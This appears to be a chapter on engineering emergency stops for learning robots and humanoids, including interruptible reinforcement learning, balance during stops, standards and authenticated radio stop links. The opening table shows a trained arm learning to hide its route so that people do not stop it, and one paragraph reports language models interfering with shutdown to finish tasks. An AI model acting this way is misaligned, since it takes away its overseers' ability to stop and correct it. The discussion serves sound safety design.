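A learning controller can still adapt to stops when separate hardware prevents it from blocking them. Suppose the packing arm learns by trial and error from rewards, gets no reward for a run that somebody stops, and can choose between three routes.

| Route | Reward if nobody stops it | Share of runs stopped | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route past the workers | 10 | Half | 5 |
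| Long route away from the workers | 6 | None | 6 |
| Short route hidden behind stacked boxes | 9 | None | 9 |

When the arm has a hidden route, it learns to pass close to people where nobody can see it coming. Fewer people then press the stop button, even though the stop circuit still works perfectly. Without that route, the arm would learn from the stops to take the long way round, which is probably what the workers want.

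Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed this kind of bias in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. But people often have to shut it down and bring it inside when it rains, so it learns to stay indoors. They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns the behaviour that would be best without any interruptions.

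Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two common methods estimate the value of an action as follows:

Sarsa: reward now + value of the next action actually taken

Q-learning: reward now + value of the best next action

Suppose the arm has set out on the short route past the workers. Carrying on is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0, and people force the arm to stand still half the time. Sarsa averages the two and values the route at 5. Q-learning uses only the value of the best next action, so it values the route at 10 however often people intervene. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not, although a small change to Sarsa fixes this.

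One of the conditions, that the agent must sometimes be able to carry on despite an interruption, does not suit an emergency stop. The agent needs this because otherwise it never learns the value of carrying on. The probability that an interruption works can approach 100 percent as learning continues, but it must start lower. That is acceptable in a simulation, but a real stop button has to work every time.

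Q-learning can also undervalue a route because of errors in the training data. If someone presses the button while the network is commanding "carry on", the log may record that the arm carried on and earned no reward. The safety relay's signalling contact can mark these moments in the log, so that engineers can treat them as forced stops or leave them out.

Engineers should still find out why workers pressed the button, and change the reward or the monitor's limits in response. Otherwise, a safely interruptible arm goes back to the short route past the workers, where people have to stop it again and again. If the policy does not learn in service, engineers have time to make these changes before the next round of training. Afterwards, they should check whether the new policy has moved its work to places where people cannot see it.

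*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that some language models sometimes interfere with a software shutdown to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes such behaviour to ambiguous instructions rather than a drive to survive. For the packing arm, either explanation is a reason to give a language model no write access to anything the stop needs.

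## Machines that are not safe when power is cut

Every stop described so far ends with the motors losing power and the machine staying where it is, so designers can keep the learning controller out of the stop. But when a two-legged robot loses power, its knees and ankles give way and it falls, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Only a working controller can keep it upright, and that controller is often a trained one.

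### Fail-passive machines and active safe states

A fail-passive machine has a safe state that persists without energy or computation. The packing arm is fail-passive once it has spring-applied brakes. So is a wheeled warehouse robot like the one in MiR's *Safety functions overview*, where pressing the emergency stop button triggers a category 0 stop and spring-applied brakes engage. An active safe state lasts only while a working controller maintains it.

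| Machine | What happens when the power goes off | Safe state | What holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | It coasts until its brakes stop it | Standing still | Springs in the brakes |
| Suspended load | It falls until a brake grips | Hanging still, or resting on the floor | A spring-applied brake, or the floor |
| Electric or vacuum gripper | It may let go | Holding the object, or empty after setting it down | Power, unless a spring or self-locking screw keeps it closed |
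| Road vehicle | It rolls on, perhaps with less steering and braking assistance | Parked away from traffic | Steering and braking control until it has parked, then the parking brake |
| Drone with rotors | It falls | On the ground | Flight control until it has landed, then the ground |
| Walking robot | It falls | Standing in balance, or sitting or kneeling | Balance control while it stands, gravity once it is down |

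A designer can often make a machine fail-passive with one extra part, such as a spring that keeps the gripper closed. The vehicle and the drone still need control, but only until they have parked or landed. A robot that stops by standing in place needs control until somebody comes to deal with it. If nobody comes, its battery eventually runs out and it falls.

The fall can do serious harm. If a robot 1.75 metres tall toppled like a rigid rod, its head would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.75), or about 7 metres per second, which is more than three times the packing arm's working speed.

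### Why a robot in mid-step has to finish the step

Freezing every joint stops a fixed arm, but a walking robot frozen with one foot in the air keeps moving, because its body still has forward speed and only one small foot supports it.

A common simplified model treats the robot as a single mass that travels at a constant height above the floor. The model gives a spot called the capture point, where the robot must have a foot if it is to come to rest:

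distance ahead of the centre of mass = v × √(h / g)

Here v is the forward speed of the centre of mass, h is its height, and g is 9.81 m/s². If the capture point lies under the foot the robot is standing on, the robot can stop by shifting its weight toward the toes. If the point lies beyond the toes, the robot has to take a step.

If the centre of mass is 0.7 metres high and moves at 0.5 metres per second, the capture point is 13 centimetres ahead. If the supporting foot reaches only 10 centimetres ahead, the robot can't stop on that foot. At 1 metre per second, the capture point is 27 centimetres ahead.

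In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain that a humanoid's stopping time depends on when the stop command arrives. The robot can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but on one foot it generally has to place the other before it can hold still. The designer therefore has to plan for the worst moment. Braking harder may not help, since too abrupt a halt can push the robot further than its balance control can correct and make it fall.

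A legged robot's controller still has to calculate where to place the foot after someone presses the emergency stop. On many humanoids, that controller is a policy trained in simulation. If the policy fails during the stop, the robot falls, so the policy is part of the safety function even if the wiring diagram shows it outside the stop circuit.

The packing arm's builder could avoid this by switching to a short, fixed braking program when somebody presses the button. A walking robot could also have a fixed stopping program, but that program would have to keep the robot balanced and would rely on the same motors, tilt sensors and battery. If the builder uses the trained policy to stop the robot instead, the policy belongs to usage level A in ISO/IEC TR 5469. This level covers AI inside a safety system, and designers need evidence about the AI itself. In the European Union, the policy may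 also need an outside assessment if it counts as "self-evolving".

### The Siemens study of a humanoid

Ding and colleagues at Siemens tried to find out where the established rating methods stop working for a humanoid. They built a work cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres around a Unitree G1, a commercially available two-legged robot. The G1 picks up a one-inch cube, walks between two stations along a conveyor and puts it down. The conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side.

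Outside the robot, the stop uses only certified parts. The light curtain and an emergency stop button connect to a safety-rated input module and a safety PLC, which sends the stop command by radio using PROFIsafe, a protocol for safety messages. Engineers can rate this part of the system with the usual methods, but Ding and colleagues have not yet calculated a PFH for their own cell and take their example figures from another Siemens design.

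None of the parts inside the robot that carry out the stop has a safety rating. A software PLC on the G1's ordinary Linux computer receives the stop command, then commands the robot's own walking policy to halt and stand. In the other Siemens design, two monitored contactors with a PFH of about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ stop the machine by cutting its power. Ding and colleagues call this difference the "fail-passive gap". The industrial software on the robot gives the stop command a standard entry point, but it does not make the computer or the policy more reliable.

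The robot also has an obstacle stop that uses its laser scanner, but the safety argument does not include this stop because nobody has established its reliability. After any stop, the robot stays halted until the operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged the stop on a control screen.

Ding and colleagues say cautiously that the halt resembles a category 1 stop. But the G1 needs power to stay standing, and while it stands, the stop looks more like category 2, which the standards do not accept for an emergency stop. Ding and colleagues leave the final classification open until someone verifies whether and when the robot's power goes off.

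### How long the robot takes to stop

The study breaks the stop down into these steps:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Settings |
| The safety PLC runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| The message crosses the radio link | 30–39 ms | Measurement |
| The robot receives and processes it | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
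| The robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measurement |

The longest times add up to 1.12 seconds, and Ding and colleagues give the worst case as about 1.1, assuming the radio works. If the link fails just before the stop message goes out, the robot reacts only when a watchdog timer detects that valid messages have stopped arriving, which can take up to 192 milliseconds. Replacing the measured 39 milliseconds with that limit raises the total to 1.27 seconds. A designer should use the higher figure, because only the watchdog limit still applies when the radio fails.

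Ding and colleagues tested this kind of failure on the moving robot. They switched off the radio access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the network cable and stopped the safety PLC, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall.

Stopping without a fall in all 12 trials is a real achievement, because cutting the power, the obvious response to a lost signal, would have made the robot fall every time. But 12 trials are weak evidence of reliability. Even if they were independent and typical, a robot that fell in 22 percent of such stops would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 12. The signal may also never have been lost at the worst moment in a step. The slowest stop took about 0.1 seconds longer than the sum of the watchdog limit, the robot's processing time and the slowest listed standstill, so some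 stops may take longer than one second. Ding and colleagues left stopping distances at different speeds and the rate of false alarms to a follow-up study.

### Does the robot fit in its cell?

The ISO 13855 formula for placing the light curtain assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second for the whole stopping time. A humanoid can also walk toward the curtain, so the table assumes that it does so at 0.5 metres per second and, to be cautious, that it keeps this speed until the end of the stop.

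| Stopping time | Distance the person covers | Distance the robot covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 s, with the measured radio delay | 1.79 m | 0.56 m | 2.35 m |
| 1.273 s, with the watchdog limit | 2.04 m | 0.64 m | 2.67 m |

This distance excludes the supplements for reaching through the curtain and for measurement uncertainty. The packing arm needed 0.63 metres including its supplements.

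These distances are large for a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. If the open side is a long one, the cell is only 1.5 metres deep, and even a robot against the back would be too close to a curtain at the edge, so the curtain would have to stand at least half a metre outside the cell. If the open side is a short one, the cell is 3 metres deep, but a robot that might walk toward the curtain could use only the 33 centimetres farthest from it.

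Faster electronics would barely help, because even with no delay before the robot started to stop, a person would still cover 1.6 metres while the robot steadied itself. Ding and colleagues propose limiting the robot's speed and where it may walk. Both help, but if the curtain's distance depends on these limits, they need their own rating, because the robot's ordinary software could otherwise violate them.

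### Predicting whether a stop would succeed

A robot that knew when a stop would end badly could avoid getting into such situations. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to recognise them. Their stop doesn't cut the power. It hands the robot to a fallback controller that brings it to a standing posture with both feet on the ground. For each state x, meaning the robot's position and movement at one instant, the network estimates:

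V(x) = the probability that a stop begun in state x ends in the standing posture within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overstretched joint

Nobody can make a real robot fall thousands of times to find out which states are safe to stop from, so Sun and colleagues recorded a G1 robot at work, copied its states into a simulator and started a stop from each one. They used the outcomes to train a network to predict which states were safe. Because most states are easy to judge, their method, PRISM, then collected more examples where the network made large errors. With about 7,300 examples, the network recognised 87.9 percent of the unsafe states in simulation, compared with 78.3 percent for a network trained on a similar number of evenly spaced examples. Evenly spaced sampling needed about 12,600 examples to reach 89.2 percent.

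In Sun and colleagues' training data, sampled evenly from moments in the simulated task, a stop would have failed in about 28 percent of cases. Typically, the robot's legs stood still but its upper body hit something as it moved to the standing posture; falls during walking were not the typical failure. The collisions happened because the fallback controller had no information about the robot's surroundings, and mostly occurred while the robot was picking up or putting down the object.

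How many unsafe states the network catches depends on how cautious its setting is:

| Test | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, most cautious setting | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Simulation, middle setting | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Simulation, least cautious setting | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| Five new recordings from the real robot | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Separate simulation with higher friction | 74.7% | 91.5% |

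In the last test, the network caught 88.8 percent of the unsafe states at the original floor friction. Higher friction, which a rubber mat could cause in a warehouse, made the robot trip during abrupt stops in ways its training had not covered.

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99 percent of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2. That figure resembles the SIL 2 limit of one failure per 100 demands, but the limit applies to functions that are rarely needed. A monitor that watches a working robot is rated by dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 2 allows less than one in a million hours. If the robot enters an unsafe state once a minute and the monitor misses 0.6 percent of these states, it misses about one every three hours.

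A rating also covers the computer that runs the monitor and how the monitor's developers specified and checked it, and a test score measures neither. Ding, Cui and Wang worked on both studies. In the Siemens study they are more cautious, and hold that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not supply the evidence for a rating.

The monitor could still be useful under the rule that learned triggers may add a stop but never block one. It could slow the robot down or start the fallback early. Sun and colleagues also suggest using it to discourage a stop that comes too soon, but that breaks the rule. If the monitor wrongly predicted a fall, the robot would keep running after somebody had pressed the button.

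### Getting down before the power goes off

A robot that kneels or sits can lose power without falling far. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company moved toward a controlled stop for its humanoid, Digit. By its third generation, Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell when communication with the controller failed. Later, the company put a safety PLC on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, which also works when communication is lost. Agility Robotics announced in 2025 that the safety PLC supports functions at PL d. That rating applies to the PLC and does not show that Digit will keep its balance.

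The next model, Digit 5, reacts to people by moving out of the way, stopping or "assuming a seated position", according to the company's announcement, quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). A promotional video shows it dropping to its knees when a person comes around a corner. The same posture would suit the end of an emergency stop, though here it is an automatic reaction to a person nearby.

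Kneeling helps because it shortens the time the controller still has to work. Suppose a balance controller fails at random once in 1,000 hours. If the robot needs three seconds to kneel, the chance that the controller fails before it finishes is less than one in a million. If the robot stands for an hour waiting for a technician, the chance is one in 1,000. The real difference is probably smaller, because kneeling is harder than standing still and people tend to press the button when something has already gone wrong.

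A rated timer can cut the power at a fixed time after the button press, whether or not the robot has finished lowering itself. This restores part of the guarantee that the packing arm has, since no policy can keep the motors running past the deadline. But the deadline has to allow for the slowest safe descent. If it is five seconds and a failed policy keeps the robot walking at 1 metre per second, the robot travels five metres before the power is cut. A second monitor could shorten this by cutting the power as soon as the robot's hips fail to sink as planned, much as SS1-r does when a motor fails to brake. The robot then falls, so everyone has to be out of its reach.

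### Support, rated balance and distance

Mechanical support can keep a robot from falling when its power is cut. An overhead rail with a harness can catch a robot when its legs give way, but the robot can then work only under the rail. A wheeled base with a low centre of mass makes the machine fail-passive again, though the robot can no longer climb stairs or cross high thresholds. Spring-applied brakes in the leg joints can hold a robot that is already standing on both feet, but a robot whose joints lock in mid-step topples.

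Safety-rated balance control would let a robot stand safely for as long as necessary. It would need at least a safety-rated computer, which Ding and colleagues list as future work, and an analysis of what the robot does when a part fails. If one of two computers or tilt sensors fails, the other can take over, but each leg has only one knee, and if its motor fails the robot can fall even when the computers' outputs match. A simple stopping controller that engineers can verify looks like a better candidate for a safety rating than the policy that walks and carries boxes. Nobody has yet shown that such a controller can safely stop a humanoid from every state its walking policy might reach.

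Keeping people away with physical barriers needs no new technology. Agility says that Digit's onboard PLC and controlled stop were "still not enough" to guarantee people's safety, so every Digit it has deployed works behind barriers. If a fence keeps everyone farther away than a falling robot can reach, cutting the power damages only the robot and its load. The fence does not protect a technician who goes in to free a stuck robot, so the robot should be down and isolated from its energy source before anyone enters.

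Barriers also remove much of the reason to buy a humanoid, which is meant to work in spaces built for people. Agility intends Digit 5 to work near people without barriers. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the robot detects people with an onboard Nvidia computer, and that Agility has brought in FORT Robotics for a separate safety pendant with which a supervisor can stop the robot. Replacing a fence with a detector makes the detector part of the safety function, so the builder has to produce evidence for the detection as well as for the balance.

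For a humanoid sold today, the most defensible combination is probably a fence, a controlled descent and a power cut within a fixed time. The fence protects people even if the other two fail.

### The coming standard for balancing robots

No published safety standard covers these machines. According to the proposal for a new one, as BSI presents it, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that need active control to stay upright, the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the service robot standard ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces. A review of 121 studies by Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

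*Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) is meant to fill the gap. It applies to two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not apply to a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person alone controls. A second part will deal with how companies build such robots into an application, where most decisions about fences and light curtains belong.

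The text is still a committee draft, and ISO has begun consulting the committee's members on it. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. Before publication, the draft needs a wider ISO vote and final approval. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the text as a European standard.

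Products will arrive before the standard does. Koetsier reports that Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that an emergency stop create no additional risk. Without a dedicated standard, a manufacturer that sells a robot that can fall has to show this through its own risk assessment. Novanta also says that the working group wants to define safety outcomes and leave the technical means to manufacturers. The finished standard may therefore set requirements for how a stop ends without settling how to rate a learned balance policy.

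### Exit states for each task

A robot that can stop safely while walking may not be able to do so with its hand inside a shelf. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should define approved exit states, the conditions in which a robot may end a task when it loses permission to continue, because stopping partway through a physical action can create new risks. Some plants already have a partial list, such as the fixed positions that valves take when they lose power, or the standard states that PackML defines for packaging machines and ISA-88 for batch processes. Gill-Lakhowal advises checking whether these cover the new robot's actions.

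For a walking robot that moves boxes, the list might look like this:

| What the robot is doing | What an abrupt halt could cause | Possible exit |
|---|---|---|
| Walking with empty hands | A fall | Finish the step, kneel, power off |
| Carrying a box | A fall with the box | Finish the step, kneel, set the box down, power off |
| Reaching into a shelf | The arm hits the shelf when the robot changes posture | Hold still, withdraw the hand slowly, kneel, power off |
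| Handing a box to a person | The box lands on the person's feet | Hold the box until the person has it or has moved away, then kneel |

Simulations by Sun and colleagues show why a robot may need more than one way to stop safely. Their robot always moved to the same standing posture, which was usually a bad choice near the conveyor. Many of the failed stops there might have succeeded if the robot had withdrawn its hand first.

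A long list of exits can be dangerous. If someone presses the button because the robot has trapped their arm in the shelf, withdrawing the hand could injure them further, and the button's signal does not include the reason it was pressed. Gill-Lakhowal separates the withdrawal of permission from a fault or a hazard, and the same distinction is useful here. When a supervisor ends a task, the robot has time to put the box back and complete a full exit. An emergency stop should use as few exits as possible, with as little movement as balance allows. A rated circuit should choose between them using simple measurements, such as the load on each foot, because a policy that has misjudged the situation could also choose the wrong exit.

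Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing exits by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's behavior with the approved plan. Random timing matters with a humanoid because a test team that always presses the button at a convenient moment will rarely catch the robot on one foot. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one stop in 1,000 fails, the team would need about 3,000 random stops without a failure. Most of these would have to be simulated, with enough real stops on the actual floor and with the actual loads to show that the simulator is accurate. Gill-Lakhowal also wants teams to record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors, which matters more when the command travels by radio.

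## Stopping a machine from a distance

A supervisor in a warehouse full of driverless vehicles can't always reach the stop button on a vehicle that is about to hit somebody, so they may carry a handheld unit with a radio stop button or watch the vehicles from a control room. But a radio link can fail without anyone noticing. Cutting the wire to a normally closed button stops the machine, but when a radio receiver picks up nothing, either nobody has pressed the button or the signal isn't getting through.

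### Stop commands and permission to run

Suppose the vehicles carry boxes at 2 metres per second. In the simplest design, the handheld unit sends a message only when somebody presses its button, so the vehicle keeps moving if a steel rack blocks the signal at that moment.

Alternatively, the unit can keep sending permission to run, for example 20 times a second. Each valid message restarts a watchdog timer in the vehicle's receiver, and if the timer runs out, the receiver stops the vehicle. This applies the closed-circuit principle to radio, with the stream of messages in place of the current in the wire.

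| What happens | Stop command only | Permission to run |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody presses the button and the link works | The vehicle stops | The vehicle stops |
| The vehicle drives out of range | It keeps going, and the button no longer works | It stops |
| The handheld unit's battery runs out | It keeps going, and the button no longer works | It stops |
| Somebody jams the frequency | It keeps going, and the button no longer works | It stops |
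| Interference blocks the link for a second while nobody is in danger | Nothing | It stops unnecessarily |

The last row shows the drawback of the second design. The vehicle can work only while the link is good, so a fault in the radio network can halt a whole warehouse.

The two designs work well together. When somebody presses the button, the unit sends a stop message, which takes effect as soon as it arrives. If the message doesn't arrive, the vehicle stops a little later because it is no longer receiving permission to run. IEC (2025) calls the first an active stop and the second a passive stop in its draft second edition of IEC 62745, the standard for cableless controls on machinery. The draft requires a passive stop whenever the handheld unit stops transmitting, so a system that only sends stop commands would not comply.

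The receiver should be a separate safety-rated unit that directly controls power to the motors. If the computer running the learned policy relayed the permission messages, a bug could make it repeat the last one forever. The handheld unit can have a similar fault if one program reads the button and another sends the messages, because the second may keep sending permission messages after the first has crashed. Each message should therefore depend on a fresh reading of the button.

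A machine that runs only while it receives a permission signal must also be able to stop safely at any moment. A walking robot has to come to a controlled halt when the signal is lost, as Ding and colleagues' humanoid did when they interrupted its radio link.

### What a safety message contains

The permission can travel over an ordinary network with a black-channel protocol such as PROFIsafe, which the Siemens humanoid cell uses. The *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016), from PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, the industry group behind the protocol, describes four checks.

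| What goes wrong | Which check detects it |
|---|---|
| A message is lost or late | Watchdog timer |
| An old message arrives again, or messages arrive in the wrong order | Sequence number |
| A message reaches the wrong machine | Sender and receiver identity |
| Interference changes part of a message | Checksum |

The message contains the data (such as the state of the button), a status byte and a 32-bit checksum, but not the sequence number. The sender and receiver each generate the same series of numbers and include the current number when they calculate the checksum. If the 5,001st message is due and a delayed copy of the 4,998th arrives, the checksum the receiver calculates does not match the one in the copy, and the receiver rejects it.

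The identity check works similarly. Every connection has a codename unique within the network, and the series of numbers starts from a value derived from that codename. A permission meant for vehicle 3 therefore fails the check on vehicle 7.

The watchdog timer restarts only when a valid message with the next number arrives. If the timer runs out or a check fails, the protocol replaces the data with zeros. Designers define the data so that zero is the safe value, usually "switch off". An operator normally has to acknowledge the error before the machine can run again.

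PROFIBUS & PROFINET International puts the rate of dangerous failures that these checks miss at less than 10⁻⁹ per hour, or 1 percent of the SIL 3 limit. The draft of IEC 62745 also limits transmission errors to 1 percent of a safety function's failure rate. If the vehicle's stop is allowed 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, undetected transmission errors may contribute 10⁻⁸ per hour. At 20 messages a second, the receiver gets 72,000 an hour, so fewer than 1.4 in 10 trillion messages may contain an undetected error. A good 32-bit checksum can meet this limit on short messages because it detects every error that affects only a few bits and misses only about one in four billion of the others.

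Other protocols follow the same principle. Control Design's *How to expand the fieldbus and enable functional safety of a robot* (2025) describes Fail Safe over EtherCAT (FSoE), which also supports functions up to SIL 3, and recommends it over CIP Safety for robots because it is faster. Having safety-rated devices at each end of the link matters more than the choice of protocol.

### How long to wait for a missing message

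Radio links lose messages all the time, so a receiver that stopped the vehicle at the first gap would be useless. Suppose the handheld unit sends a message every 50 milliseconds, or 1,728,000 a day, and the link loses 1 percent of them independently of one another. If the vehicle stops after n misses in a row, then:

false stops per day ≈ 1,728,000 × 0.01ⁿ

| Misses before the vehicle stops | Longest wait | Distance at 2 m/s | False stops |
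|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 ms | 0.1 m | About 17,000 a day |
| 2 | 100 ms | 0.2 m | About 170 a day |
| 3 | 150 ms | 0.3 m | Almost 2 a day |
| 4 | 200 ms | 0.4 m | One every 58 days |
| 5 | 250 ms | 0.5 m | One every 16 years |

A threshold of four misses seems reasonable for one vehicle, but with 100 vehicles it causes almost two false stops a day across the warehouse.

The vehicle travels the full 0.4 metres only if the link fails just as somebody presses the button. A designer still has to allow for this case, because people may rely on the stop at that moment. If the vehicle otherwise takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s², its stopping distance rises from 1.2 to 1.6 metres.

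Some machines must stop sooner than that. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) describes mobile control panels that send a sign of life every 4 to 8 milliseconds, with watchdog timeouts typically below 30 milliseconds and sometimes below 10. If the panel sends a message every 8 milliseconds and the timeout is 10 milliseconds, a single lost message stops the machine.

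### Why real losses are worse

The calculation holds only if losses are independent, and on a real radio link they usually aren't. When a forklift parks in the way or another transmitter starts up, several messages in a row can be lost.

Suppose the link still loses 1 percent of its messages on average, but after each loss the next message has a 50 percent chance of being lost too. There are then about 8,640 bursts of losses a day, and one in eight of them lasts for at least four messages. The vehicle stops 1,080 times a day instead of once every 58 days. To get back to one false stop in about two months, the designer would have to make the vehicle wait for 20 misses in a row before stopping. That takes a second, during which the vehicle travels 2 metres.

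Sending messages more often helps when losses are independent, but an obstacle that blocks the signal for half a second blocks every message sent in that time. A designer therefore needs to measure how long gaps in the signal last on the actual site.

Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, compared delays on Wi-Fi 6 and a private 5G network in an office with other Wi-Fi traffic. They tested each network in five configurations, with 10,000 message cycles per test. In the most protected configuration, Wi-Fi averaged 5.5 milliseconds and 5G averaged 30.9. But the longest delay was 77 milliseconds on Wi-Fi and 59 on 5G. Every Wi-Fi test would have exceeded a 70-millisecond limit at least once, and no 5G test would have. Beuster and colleagues conclude that 5G allows a shorter and more reliable watchdog time, even though it is slower on average.

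They also describe the 5G delays as bounded, but the tests can't show that. Even if none of 10,000 messages exceeds a limit, the true share of late messages could still be about 3 in 10,000. At 20 messages a second, that would be roughly 500 a day.

The same group had earlier timed a wireless stop over private 5G, from the emergency stop button or light barrier to the output. *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time on a Private 5G* (2024) reports that more than 99 percent of the signals arrived in under 99 milliseconds and the slowest took 113.5 milliseconds. The group's worst-case estimate gives a minimum distance of 0.3 metres from the moving parts for a hand moving at 2 metres per second. These times cover only the signal's path, so a designer has to add the machine's stopping time.

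A second radio on a different frequency can shorten the wait. The vehicle may keep running if a valid permission arrives over either radio. This doesn't weaken the stop, because each message still has to pass every check and both radios send the state of the same button. If each link independently loses 1 percent of its messages, both lose the same message once in 10,000 times. The vehicle can then stop after two misses, a wait of 100 milliseconds, with only one false stop every 58 days. Much of this benefit is lost if a steel rack blocks both signals at once.

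The vehicle can also slow down where coverage is poor. At half a metre per second, it travels only half a metre even during a one-second wait.

False stops are a safety problem as well as a nuisance. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International warns that they may tempt production staff to tamper with or remove the safety function.

### Why a checksum does not stop a forger

Random interference is very unlikely to change a message and its checksum in a way that still matches, but the checksum doesn't prevent forgery. Its formula is public, so anyone who can imitate the handheld unit's signal can write "permission to run", calculate the right checksum and send both. Sequence numbers and codenames don't prevent this either, because they weren't designed to be secret.

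Authentication adds a secret key that only the handheld unit and the vehicle hold. The unit computes a message authentication code from the key, the message and a counter, and attaches the code to the message. The vehicle repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Someone without the key cannot work out the code, even after seeing thousands of valid messages.

The counter protects against replay. Without it, an attacker could record a genuine permission while the vehicle is running and play it back after the supervisor has pressed stop. The code on the recording would be correct, because the real unit produced it. With the counter, the vehicle refuses the recording because it has already accepted a permission with that number. The counter must not return to zero after a battery change, or old recordings become valid again.

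Security researchers have found industrial radio controllers that accepted recorded or imitated commands. Some used a code that never changed between messages. The draft of IEC 62745 now has a clause on cybersecurity and an annex that grades protection against jamming and replay.

Authentication adds little delay. Beuster and colleagues added a four-byte code to messages on IO-Link Wireless, a short-range radio system for sensors and switches, and the average delay rose from 1.50 to 1.86 milliseconds. A random guess at the code has about a one in four billion chance of being right, so an attacker sending 20 guesses a second would need almost seven years on average.

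The extra bytes limit the system more than the calculation does. With a cycle of 5 milliseconds, one radio track could serve eight devices without safety messages, four with the safety header and checksum, and two with the authentication code. A warehouse with 40 wireless stop buttons would need 20 tracks instead of ten to authenticate them all, unless it accepted a slower cycle.

The 2016 description of PROFIsafe instead leaves security to the network around the protocol, with guarded gateways between closed zones, and says Wi-Fi's standard protections are sufficient for the radio link. These measures keep outsiders away, but a device already inside the zone can still forge messages. On a vehicle with a learned policy, the computer that runs the policy is one such device. If the handheld unit and the safety receiver share a key that this computer doesn't have, it can relay their messages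 but cannot forge a permission.

No code can get a message through a jammed frequency, so an attacker with a jammer can always stop vehicles that need permission to run. Authentication prevents the more dangerous attack, in which an attacker keeps a vehicle moving after somebody has tried to stop it.

### Lost keys, wrong machines and restarting

If a handheld unit loses its key, perhaps because of a memory fault, the vehicle rejects its messages and stops. This is safe but inconvenient, and if every key expires on the same night, the whole fleet stops at once. A stolen unit is more dangerous because it can still give a vehicle permission to run. Each pair of unit and vehicle should therefore have its own key, so the warehouse can cancel one without affecting the others.

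Authentication doesn't help a supervisor who picks up the wrong remote control unit. If a supervisor holding the unit for vehicle 3 sees vehicle 7 heading for a colleague, pressing the button stops vehicle 3 instead. The European Union requires every remote control unit to clearly identify the machine it controls, and requires the machine to respond only to the intended units. A label formally meets the first requirement, but people in a hurry don't read labels. A light that flashes on the paired vehicle, or a test stop at the start of each shift, is more likely to reveal the mistake in time.

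Faulty settings can cause the same confusion. Some units store their machine's address in a row of tiny switches, and one wrong switch can connect the unit to a neighbouring machine. The IEC wants an additional check on such switches and considers factory-set addresses more robust, because users cannot change them by accident or on purpose.

If one stop button halts all nearby vehicles, the operator doesn't have to choose which to stop. But a vehicle that needs permission from each of ten handheld units to run will make about ten times as many false stops as one that needs permission from a single unit.

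Anyone who sees a person in danger should be able to stop the vehicle without a password or training, because ISO 13850 requires that a single human action be enough. Only people who can check that the area is clear should be able to restart it. The draft of IEC 62745 specifies a key switch or access code to prevent unauthorised use, which should apply to starting and driving but never to stopping.

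The same reasoning applies to the radio messages. A vehicle is safer if it accepts a doubtful stop message but requires full proof that a permission to run is genuine. Rejecting stop messages that lack a valid code would do little to prevent pranks, since a prankster with a jammer can stop the vehicle anyway, and it could cause a genuine stop to fail.

The vehicle must not start moving just because the signal has returned. Under the draft, the receiver must first get a message with no movement command in it, and the operator must then take a deliberate action, such as releasing a control and pressing it again. Otherwise, a joystick left pushed forward would move the vehicle as soon as the link recovered.

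A supervisor who restarts a vehicle remotely also may not see someone standing behind it. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* describes an IDEC product that can trigger an emergency stop remotely but requires a manual reset before the machine runs again. Someone then has to walk to the machine after every false stop, which is another reason to choose the timeout carefully.

### The dead button that looks live

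A handheld emergency stop button may look ready to use even when it is switched off, out of range or paired with something else, whereas a wired one is always connected to its machine. Hoist Magazine points out that an untrained person who finds a cableless controller beside a machine doesn't know whether it is active or which machine it belongs to, and might waste time pressing buttons that do nothing.

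ISO 13850 deals with this in clause 4.3.8, which IDEC quotes on its website. At least one emergency stop device must be permanently available on the machine itself. The designer must also take at least one measure against confusing active and inactive buttons:

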